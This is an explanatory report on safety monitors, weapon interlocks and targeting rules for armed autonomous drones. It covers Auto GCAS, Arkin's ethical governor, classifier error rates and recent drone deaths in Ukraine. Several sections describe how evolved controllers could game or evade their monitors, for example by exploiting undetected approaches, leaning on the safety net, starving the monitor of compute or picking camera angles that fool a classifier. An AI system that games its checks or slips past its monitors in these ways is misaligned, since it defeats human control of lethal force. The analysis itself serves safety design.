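Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order was reasonable, since one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds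 before the last possible moment to avoid the ground.

The US Navy has tested a similar system for older F/A-18 fighters. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports 64 flights covering 177 test points, with minor anomalies that required no design changes. Sixteen of the flights were flown only to check for false warnings and recoveries. Even if the test points had been random samples of ordinary flying, 177 successes would support only a failure rate below about 1.7 per cent. The tests were more useful for checking the simulator, which pilots found matched the real aircraft. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the newer Super Hornets and Growlers would also get the protection.

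This record shows that a simple monitor can take over a fast aircraft and save it, but not how well the monitor would contain an evolved controller. Pilots want to avoid the ground, and the monitor rarely has to intervene. With a controller whose score rewarded low flying, it might have to intervene several times per flight.

### Monitors for learned controllers

Singletary and colleagues came closer to that situation by telling a pilot to try to break the limits. In September 2024 they flew their blending system on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with a border, a minimum and maximum height, and a limit on acceleration. Across 14 tests, the pilot repeatedly turned towards the border and dived at the floor. The aircraft never crossed the border or left the permitted height range.

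The aircraft exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g because it responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model did. When the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The system also began to intervene rather far from the floor.

Fourteen successes support only a failure rate below 19 per cent, by the exact version of the rule for clean test records. The model ignores wind, as the first border calculation did, and treats the aircraft as a single point. Singletary and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the model. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, so they suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack. A monitor protects only the limits that someone has given it, and its corrections may push the aircraft towards breaching others.

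Tests with learned controllers have been more modest. Collins Aerospace and its partners added a monitor to a learned system that steers an aircraft on the ground. When they simulated a defect in the learned system, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers a similar arrangement as a way to certify neural networks. None of this work tested a monitor on an armed aircraft with an evolved controller.

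### False positions and damaged wings

A monitor can act only on its sensor data. Suppose an enemy's false navigation signal makes the drone appear 200 metres further from the border than it is. In still air, the monitor would trigger the turn when the drone appeared to be 214 metres from the border but was actually 14 metres away, so the drone would fly 200 metres past the border.

Engineers can program the monitor to reject missing or implausible readings, such as one that shows a sudden jump in position. But if the reported position drifts from the true one by a metre each second, the error reaches 200 metres in less than four minutes without any jump. A second kind of sensor could reveal the drift if the same interference did not affect both sensors.

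When Auto GCAS detects a bad sensor, it stops intervening, because a faulty navigation unit might otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. That makes sense with a pilot on board, but on an uncrewed aircraft it would leave the evolved controller in charge with nothing to check it. Designers would need another fallback, such as climbing and flying home on whatever instruments still worked, and they would have to show that this was safe as well.

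The model of the aircraft can also become wrong during a mission. If damage keeps the drone from banking beyond 30 degrees, its turning radius grows from 173 metres to 299, so the drone needs 340 metres to avoid the border in still air. A monitor that still assumed a 45-degree bank would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues suggest modelling a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction, but a range wide enough to include serious damage would make the monitor intervene much earlier on every flight.

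### When monitors disagree

An aircraft with several limits may have several monitors, and one may command a left turn while another commands a right. Averaging the commands does not solve this, because the two turns can cancel out into straight flight, as they could in the drones that combined avoidance turns.

NASA designed its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which grew out of Auto GCAS, to settle such conflicts. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, separate monitors detect dangers such as the ground and other aircraft. A central function called the "Moral Compass" gives control to whichever task has the most serious consequences. Its rules put people's safety ahead of property and property ahead of the mission, so EVAA may let an uncrewed aircraft crash rather than hit one carrying people.

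The pandemic kept the team from finishing its flight tests. NASA reports that in simulators, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far better than the standards then being considered for small drones.

A ranking decides which monitor takes priority, but the lower-ranked monitor's limit may still be broken. If the only way to avoid an airliner is to cross a border, the drone will cross it. To prevent that, the system has to act before the two limits conflict. Singletary and colleagues did this by using a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre for every limit and treating the smallest remaining margin as the margin for the whole system. The method works for fixed borders and heights, but another aircraft could still fly into the path of the turn.

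Armed forces might also reject NASA's ranking and accept a greater risk to the aircraft or to property for an important mission. Someone would have to write that choice into the rules before the flight.

### Interruptions in combat

An unnecessary intervention is usually just a nuisance in training, but if a monitor levels the wings while the aircraft is dodging a missile in combat, the missile may hit. An enemy who knew when the monitor would act could also try to drive the aircraft towards a border or the ground, then aim at where the backup turn would take it.

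Frequent checks make even a low rate of false alarms a problem. If a monitor decides 100 times a second and wrongly intervenes once in 100,000 decisions, it will interrupt the controller about 3.6 times an hour. Designers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss more real dangers.

Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying. A commander might want the same choice for an armed drone. The evolved controller must not have access to that setting, because it might score better by shrinking the buffers.

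### Sharing a computer

A monitor that shares hardware with the evolved controller is not fully separate from it. If both run on the same processor, a controller that uses too much computing time can delay the monitor, and each second of delay brings the drone 41 metres closer to the border. If they share memory, a fault in the controller might overwrite the monitor's limits. The evolved tic-tac-toe player crashed its opponents by making them run out of memory, which required no knowledge of how their programs worked.

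Putting the safety system and the controller on separate parts of one chip may not isolate them from each other. In Thompson's evolved circuit, components with no connection to the main circuit still affected how well it worked.

Existing fighters don't always keep the safety and control functions on separate computers. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy wanted to add the Super Hornet's system through new software for the jet's map and flight-control computers. Sharing a computer is less worrying with a human pilot, who can't corrupt its memory by flying badly. For an evolved controller, a separate computer with its own power supply and position sensor would be safer, though it would add weight and cost. The monitor should also have to send a regular "heartbeat" signal, so that the aircraft can treat silence as a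 failure.

### Evolving with a safety net

Designers may want to include the monitor in the simulator too, so that the controller evolves to cope with interruptions. Reinforcement-learning researchers often do something similar and call the monitor a shield. But if the monitor always turns the drone back in time, the controller isn't penalised for flying straight at the border. Evolution may then favour controllers that rely on the monitor to turn the drone, much as Howard and Elfes's short tether allowed the evolution of controllers that flew badly on a longer one.

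Frequent reliance on the monitor can erase most of the benefit of having two layers. Suppose the monitor fails once in 1,000 interventions. If it has to intervene once in 1,000 flights, the drone will cross the border about once in a million flights, but if it has to intervene on every flight, the drone will cross once in 1,000.

Even those figures hold only if the monitor's failures are independent of the controller's behaviour. If the monitor fails to detect one kind of approach to the border, and crossing the border raises the score, selection will favour controllers that happen to use that approach. Ofria's organisms evolved to evade a test in the same way.

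Designers could deduct points for every intervention, which discourages the controller from relying on the monitor but also rewards any behavior the monitor fails to catch. They could instead evolve the controller without the monitor, end each simulated flight when the aircraft reaches the border, and add the monitor afterwards. The controller would then have had no chance to adapt to the monitor's gaps, but nobody would know how it behaves when the monitor hands back control. Testing the two together could show this. Engineers should also test the controller alone and count how often it would have needed intervention.

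### Locking the weapon

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents two things from happening together, such as a lift moving while its doors are open. On an armed aircraft, an interlock could prevent a weapon from firing unless some condition holds.

A separate safety system can easily enforce a condition for firing when the condition is a physical signal. Suppose the firing circuit gets power only through a relay, and the relay closes only while a separate receiver detects a coded radio signal from a commander. The evolved controller can send any number of firing requests, but the circuit has no current without the signal. The logic has two inputs, the request and the permission, so an engineer can check all four combinations. It doesn't matter how many programs evolution tried, as long as none of them can control the relay or supply power another way.

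The interlock also has a simple fallback, because it can block the weapon from firing whenever the signal is missing. Flight control has no equivalent, since an aircraft in the air must always do something next. However, the fallback lets an enemy disarm the drone by jamming the radio.

The commander could switch the weapon on for an hour or for a particular area instead of approving each attack. An interlock can enforce both limits with a clock and a position sensor, but it must allow for the weapon's range. A missile that can fly 20 kilometres could still land outside the area if it is fired 5 kilometres inside the border.

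To enforce a rule about targets, such as "never fire at an ambulance", the interlock would need a signal that the target is an ambulance, and no switch or clock provides one. Another program would have to infer it from camera or radar data, in which an ambulance may be half hidden, badly lit or unlike any in the program's training examples. Engineers can prove that the interlock blocks the shot whenever that program reports an ambulance, but they can't fully verify the program itself, because they can't write an exact description of every image that contains an ambulance.

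A second recognition program might add little protection, because both programs could fail on the same muddy or damaged vehicles, just as Feldt's evolved programs tended to fail on the same landings. In those cases, the interlock would allow the missile launch even though it was working as designed.

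## Can the rules on what may be attacked be written and checked?

Engineers can only partly write and check the rules on what may be attacked. They can do so fully when a rule depends on something an instrument measures, such as a position, a time or a coded signal. But the main rules of war depend on categories, such as "combatant" or "excessive harm to civilians". Code can enforce these rules only by relying on another program's estimate of who or what belongs in each category.

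### Distinction and proportionality

Two principles of the law of war govern most decisions to attack. Under distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. They may not aim at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, or at civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

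These principles are much harder to turn into a specification than a minimum height is. Engineers can add a margin for an altimeter's error, but no instrument measures whether a soldier has surrendered. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands stops being a lawful target within a second or so. There is also no agreed number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive", and the military advantage they are weighed against depends on a commander's plans, which the aircraft's sensors can't detect.

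Designers therefore have to use proxies, which are detectable signs that usually go with the category. A 2016 post on Oxford University's politics blog mentioned facial recognition and the recognition of gestures or intentions as possible proxies a learning weapon might use for "combatant". Some missiles already scan an area for a match to a stored picture, but a person chose the target in the picture. A proxy can also fail, as GenProg's sorting test did when an empty list passed it.

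### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write these rules as software is the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It is a safety monitor for weapons, placed between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a prototype in 2009 with US Army funding.

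The governor stores each rule as a short record. The record shows whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from and whether it is active on this mission, and it includes a logical formula. The formula that protects cultural sites is

$$\text{TargetDiscriminated}\ \wedge\ \text{TargetNearCulturalLandmark},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and "discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the governor forbids the attack. Rules from the law of war stay in memory from one mission to the next, and the design requires a special two-key permission to change them. Orders for a single mission are stored separately.

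The governor handles a proposed attack in five steps:

1. It turns sensor data, maps and orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. If the certainty of the identification is below a threshold that people set before the mission, it blocks the attack.
3. If any active prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. If no obligation applies, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", it blocks the attack.
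5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would destroy the target with the least other harm. If that harm is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

The prototype limits collateral damage according to a rating of the target's importance from 1 to 5. It tolerates no damage for a target rated 1, low damage at 2, medium damage at 3 and 4, and high damage at 5. Arkin and colleagues describe these values as hypothetical. These limits turn proportionality into something a computer can check, but proving that the software follows them would not show that the limits match the law.

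Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that the logic doesn't have to be deep, because the rules are so explicit in many cases. That is true of "do not attack outside the kill zone", but less true of a rule about surrender. The governor's algorithm has a line that reclassifies enemies as non-combatants if they surrender or are wounded, but another part of the system has to recognise that they have surrendered.

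### A funeral and a taxi

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. The drone's controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, which makes it a fair stand-in for an untrusted controller, though it was not evolved.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site.

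In another, the drone found a convoy close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The convoy had an importance rating of 2. By the prototype's invented figures, a 500-pound bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying it and a missile had a 20 per cent chance. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, found one that spared both, and permitted the attack, although it might kill the people in the taxi. If the commander had rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, the governor would have had to reject that release and try a weaker weapon.

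The demonstrations show that the logic can block a forbidden attack and adjust a permitted one. They did not test whether a drone can recognise its targets. Arkin and colleagues state as a major assumption that accurate identification will be possible in the confusion of war.

The design also lets an operator override a constraint. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) discusses the consequences of such overrides and describes a companion program that advises operators on their responsibility before a mission. Paul Hyman, a technology writer, reports that the system would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

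### Sharkey's objections

Noel Sharkey, who led the Gaak experiment and is a prominent critic of machine targeting, argues that robots can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, especially when fighters wear no uniform. Sharkey also argues that the law has no definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. The main treaty defines civilians largely as people who don't belong to the armed forces. Proportionality, in Sharkey's view, requires human judgement that nobody knows how to compute.

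Arkin replies that recognition is hard for soldiers too, and that robots may eventually do it better. Arkin also says that an autonomous weapon would be restricted in the same sense as a soldier, because people would give it a mission and it could use force only to support that mission.

Arkin's comparison with soldiers is a reasonable way to decide whether a machine would be an improvement. But it is a lower standard than a safety limit, which the aircraft must never break. It also leaves Sharkey's point about definitions largely unanswered. A program might recognise tanks better than any soldier, but unless someone defines "civilian", engineers would have no specification for checking its judgements about people.

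### A perfectly enforced rule with a false input

Suppose a drone uses a classifier, a program that assigns images to categories, and its rule is "block the launch unless the classifier reports a military truck with a score of at least 0.90". Suppose also that engineers have proved that the software enforces this rule in every case, and that the weapon has an interlock.

A farmer drives a green lorry with a canvas cover along a track, and a hedge half hides the lorry. The classifier labels it a military truck with a score of 0.93. The drone fires and kills the farmer, although the rule worked as proved. The limits on what computers can decide about programs did not cause this failure, since the rule is trivial to check.

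An evolved controller could make such errors more common. It chooses the drone's path, so it determines the angle and distance from which the camera films the lorry. If the fitness function rewards every attack that the rule permits, selection will favour approaches that raise the classifier's score, including angles from which a farm lorry looks military. This is a prediction, but Ofria's digital organisms got past their test through the same kind of selection. Designers could instead reward only attacks on targets that the simulator records as lawful, which would help if simulated images fooled the classifier in the same ways as real ones.

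### How often would the drone be wrong?

A classifier's error rate doesn't show how many attacks would hit the wrong target, because that also depends on how many of the vehicles in view are lawful targets.

Suppose a drone passes over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets, and its classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind. It flags 95 of the 100 lawful targets and 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles. If the drone attacked everything it flagged, 495 of its 590 attacks, or 84 per cent, would be on vehicles that are not lawful targets.

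In general, if the classifier has an error rate $e$ and a share $s$ of the vehicles are lawful targets, the share of flagged vehicles that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s)+(1-e)s}.$$

| Lawful targets among vehicles in view | Wrong at a 5% error rate | Wrong at a 1% error rate | Wrong at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 50% | 9% |
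| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 91% | 50% |

A classifier that works tolerably well against a column of tanks could therefore be disastrous on a busy road.

Engineers can require a higher score before the drone fires. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but left half the targets undetected, the drone in the first example would flag 50 targets and about 10 other vehicles, so one attack in six would still be on the wrong vehicle. Repeated looks help less than they seem to, because five pictures of the same lorry from nearly the same angle will probably produce the same mistake. If the errors were independent and each look had a 5 per cent error rate, all five would be wrong only about three times in ten million.

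### The Swedish drone test

In January 2026 a small drone chose its own target and struck it on a snowy test range in Sweden. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar report from September, says that software from the Swedish company Scaleout detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. The drone then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's limits and started it, and a standby pilot had a continuous radio link but did not intervene. The TechRadar report, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), notes that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

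Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes what appears to be the same test. A neural network searches about 30 camera frames a second for vehicles, and a weighted formula ranks the ones it finds. The network learned from examples, and Scaleout doesn't describe any part of the system as evolved. The drone estimated its target's position to within 1 or 2 metres, but Scaleout doesn't report how often the network misidentifies a vehicle. Scaleout lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The list doesn't include an armoured engineering vehicle, and neither account explains the difference.

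Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) reports that the screen in the demonstration showed an 89 per cent probability of identification. That is the software's score for one vehicle, not a measured success rate. Even a well-calibrated score depends on the share of training images that showed the target. If half did, 89 per cent would mean odds of about 8 to 1 in favour. On a road where only one vehicle in 100 is a target, the same image would imply a probability of about 8 per cent.

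### What an attack area and a time limit guarantee

The map in the Swedish test is a limit that engineers can check. If the drone measures its position correctly and the designers allow for the weapon's range and blast, an attack area guarantees that no weapon lands outside it. The drone still selects the targets inside the area.

The commander can still reduce errors a great deal by choosing an area with few civilians. By the table's figures, moving from a road where one vehicle in 100 is a lawful target to an area where half the vehicles are lawful targets would cut the share of wrong attacks from 84 to 5 per cent with the same classifier. Reducing the classifier's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent on the original road would cut that share only to 50 per cent.

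False navigation signals weaken this limit because they shift the attack area along with the drone's reported position. Commanders may also come to treat anything inside the area as hostile, although being there doesn't make a farmer a combatant.

The commander's information about the area also goes out of date as people move. A car 5 kilometres outside the boundary, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, could be inside it six minutes after the commander last looked. A time limit reduces this problem by disabling the weapon at a set moment. It needs only a clock, so radio jamming can't extend it unless the clock depends on an outside signal. But the drone still chooses its targets until the time runs out, and the limit may be hard to set. Two minutes might be safe near a road, but Barlow and Oh's drone would cover only about 5 kilometres in that time and might find nothing. If missions often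 run out of time, operators may get used to renewing the permission without looking at the area again.

### Lists of target types

A list of permitted types guarantees only that the drone attacks what its classifier labels as one of those types. The value of that guarantee depends on what is on the list. InternetUA points out that the Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Instruments can measure a radar signal, so a rule to attack only certain signals is much closer to a height limit than a rule to attack only combatants is. But the drone can't tell from the signal whether an ambulance is parked beside the radar or whether the crew is trying to surrender. The list also doesn't control where a missile lands if it isn't meant to hit, as with ALPHA's diversionary shot.

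An enemy can disguise vehicles, and may learn what the drones look for by recovering one. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of a Russian drone.

The classifier may also change. Scaleout acknowledges that camouflage, Arctic conditions and new kinds of target make recognition worse over time, and it offers a system that retrains the classifier on data from the field and sends new versions to drones without manual intervention. Pixel Magazine says the aim is to let drones adapt from desert to city within a day. Retraining could correct errors quickly, but an error rate measured for one version might not apply to a version sent out later the same day.

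### A person who approves each attack

With a suitable interlock, requiring human approval guarantees that the weapon won't fire until someone sends the signal, but not that this person understood what they were approving. The machine usually finds the targets and selects the images the operator sees, so the operator may never learn about a civilian just outside the frame.

Even so, a careful operator could prevent many wrong attacks. In the example with 590 flagged vehicles, suppose the operator approves all 95 lawful targets and catches 90 per cent of the 495 errors. About 50 wrong attacks would go ahead, making up 34 per cent of all attacks instead of 84 per cent. If the operator trusts the machine too much and catches only half of the errors, 72 per cent of the attacks would still be wrong.

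Operators may also feel less responsible when a machine proposes the attack. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) uses the term "moral buffer" for the way autonomous weapons can weaken a sense of responsibility.

Speed makes careful checking harder. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026) describes a January 2026 test in Florida in which one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets at the same time. If an operator needs 20 seconds to examine each target, checking three takes a minute, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres. Janes (2026) reports that a British test in April used eight drones, and that the plan for real operations was for AI to control the swarm and people to decide on lethal force. Checking eight targets at the same rate would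 take nearly three minutes.

Jamming can prevent approval altogether. Fortune (2025) describes Russian jammers that disrupt radio signals in Ukraine and make drones veer off course or crash. If a drone needs a signal to fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming that signal, which gives armed forces a strong reason to let it attack without a link. A designer might compromise by letting the drone fire if no answer arrives in time, but the operator could then only veto an attack, and an enemy could jam the veto.

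### Could machines respect the limits better than soldiers?

Arkin thinks that robots may eventually behave more humanely in battle than people do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself when it is unsure who is in front of it, and it doesn't act out of fear or revenge. Software also doesn't get tired. Zampaglione and colleagues add that drone crews suffer from fatigue, distress and mental overload even far from the fighting, and that this slows their reactions and causes mistakes.

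This argument is persuasive for limits that depend on measurements. A drone that stores a hospital's coordinates can check them as reliably before its hundredth attack as before its first, while a person at the end of a long shift might misread the map. The coordinates may be out of date, but that would mislead a person too.

Consistency can also do harm when a limit depends on recognising a category. Five hundred soldiers will make different mistakes, but 500 drones with the same classifier may all misidentify the same model of farm lorry as a military truck until someone notices. Engineers could then correct all the drones with one update, which is far quicker than retraining 500 soldiers.

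To test whether machines would make fewer mistakes overall than soldiers, researchers could give both the same images and the same time to decide, then count the errors of each. Neither the ethical governor's demonstrations nor the published accounts of the Swedish test include such a comparison.

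## How have armed autonomous aircraft behaved, and what proof do the rules demand?

There is too little public evidence to show how reliably armed autonomous aircraft stay within their limits, and no known case involves an evolved controller. Two reports from the war in Ukraine attribute deaths to such aircraft, one based on a drone maker's account and the other mainly on wreckage that one side in the war examined. The rules require tests, reviews and senior approval before such an aircraft enters service, but not a mathematical proof that it will respect a limit.

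### Dogfights with a safety pilot on board

The best-known flights of learned fighter controllers took place on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later tested their safety monitor. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it 21 times with controllers produced by machine learning, mainly reinforcement learning. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour, but fired no real weapons.

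Safety pilots aboard the X-62A were ready to switch the software off, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights. The software may still have broken flight rules, since a pilot might let a brief, harmless breach pass, and DARPA did not include a count of breaches in the announcement.

An earlier DARPA contest showed why such a count would be useful. In August 2020 a controller trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. The contest did not enforce those rules, so the controller was not penalized for breaking them.

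Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the X-62A's flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not test one fixed controller. Even if they had, 21 flights without a breach would support only the claim that the breach rate is below about 13 per cent.

### Live missiles

In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar announced that its uncrewed jet, the Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a missile. Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat did the same over Australia in December. The MQ-28 was not acting as an armed autonomous aircraft in the sense used here, because the crew of an early-warning aircraft authorised its shot. Neither company described its controller as evolved.

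The smaller drones that fired or dropped weapons in Sweden and Florida in early 2026 also had people supervising them. A successful shot shows that the aircraft can find and hit a target. To learn whether it stays within its safety limits, testers would have to give it chances to break them and publish how often it did.

### The swarm near Bakhmut

In June 2026 news outlets in several countries reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. The reports trace back to one source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event in London. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) dates the attack to 2024.

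According to InternetUA, Kokhanovskyy described quadcopters that flew a programmed route to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which AI was supposed to find and attack any target in a set area. People later flew piloted drones over the area, saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That conclusion could be wrong, because artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers on the front line.

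Kokhanovskyy's role is unclear. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reports that he supplied the technology and called the attack a test that never led to wider use. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his current company took no part, although he had first-hand knowledge. Both accounts could be true if he supplied the technology through another business. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the whole story as a manufacturer's claim.

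The later *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) is less cautious. It says the swarm killed "at least two combatants", which is a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

The reports don't explain how the controller was made. The only limit they describe is the attack area, where, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "we know everything will be dead". A drone that followed that limit perfectly would still attack a wounded soldier or a farmer inside it. The reports also don't establish what each of the ten drones hit or whether any left the area.

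### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, during an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and most other accounts rely on it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

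Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found cameras in the wreckage of the drones but no antennas for an operator to steer them. The drone that killed the three was one of about six flying together, none of which sent radio signals. The drones carried small Nvidia computers. One of the computers was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, where it would pick its own final target, such as a propane tank.

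The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two of the drones and photographed the computer in each. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so readers must rely on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in the case. Their account is plausible because the other drones carried similar equipment. The drone's target recognition came from training, and none of the reports describes any part of the drone as evolved.

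Accounts of the last moments differ slightly. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that the debris killed the three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Either way, the immediate cause was a flying error during an attack on a target that people had chosen, the petrol station. A monitor that kept the drone away from walls might have saved the victims, but better recognition of propane tanks would not have. The reports mention no safety limit set for the drone.

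More cases are likely. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has described Ukrainian tests in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests in Crimea.

Some future controllers may be written with AI programming tools. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for an autonomous swarm of attack drones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company disrupted every operation it describes. Software written this way is not necessarily evolved. No public evidence connects this group with the Zaporizhzhia drone.

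### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An older failure is much better documented, though it involved ground-based missile batteries with human-written software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery misidentified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and both crew members died. On 2 April, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

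Patriot was an approved weapon that had been in service for years. A British board of inquiry found that its criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, because they covered many missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado it shot down was probably not sending the signal that would have identified it as friendly.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that this identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises. The batteries worked largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had planned for, but in Iraq the crews faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

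The task force also considered how many chances there were for a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the batteries probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns in two million observations would be a rate of one per million. To rule out a rate that high, testers would have needed about three million trials without a mistaken shootdown, in conditions like those over Iraq.

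### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The task force could make this estimate because it knew roughly how many aircraft and batteries were involved. No such figure is public for the Zaporizhzhia drones. One fatal crash of this kind would be a rate of 2 per cent if Russia had sent 50 of them, but 0.02 per cent if it had sent 5,000.

The number of failures is also unknown. A drone without a radio link sends back no pictures, so its operators may never learn what it hit. Armed forces tend to publicise their successes and their enemies publicise civilian deaths, so a missile that lands harmlessly in a field may go unreported.

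Outsiders would also have to know what counts as a failure. Meduza reports that some of the Russian drones did not explode, which was a failure for the people who launched them but spared anyone nearby. To count how often a drone broke its limits, an analyst would need its specification, which the makers keep secret. Even a correct failure rate might be out of date by the time anyone calculated it, because the makers may have changed the software.

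### What the Pentagon requires

Since outsiders can't judge these weapons by their record, much depends on the checks that governments make before using them. The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

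The directive calls for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic tests. Together these must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

- work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions;
- be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the damage they cause.

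The second requirement comes close to a safety limit on time and place. But the directive sets no figure for "sufficient confidence", so one test team might accept 300 flights without a failure while another might demand 30,000.

Most new autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks.

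"Semi-autonomous" weapons are also exempt. These are meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The makers of a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia could therefore argue that the operator had selected a group of targets, the tanks at one petrol station, even though the drone chose which tank to hit. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement matters because the label can determine whether anyone senior reviews the weapon.

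### Fewer testers

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The cut left fewer independent people to ask whether a simulator was realistic or whether a repaired controller needed more flights. It did not halve the amount of testing, because the armed services run most of the tests.

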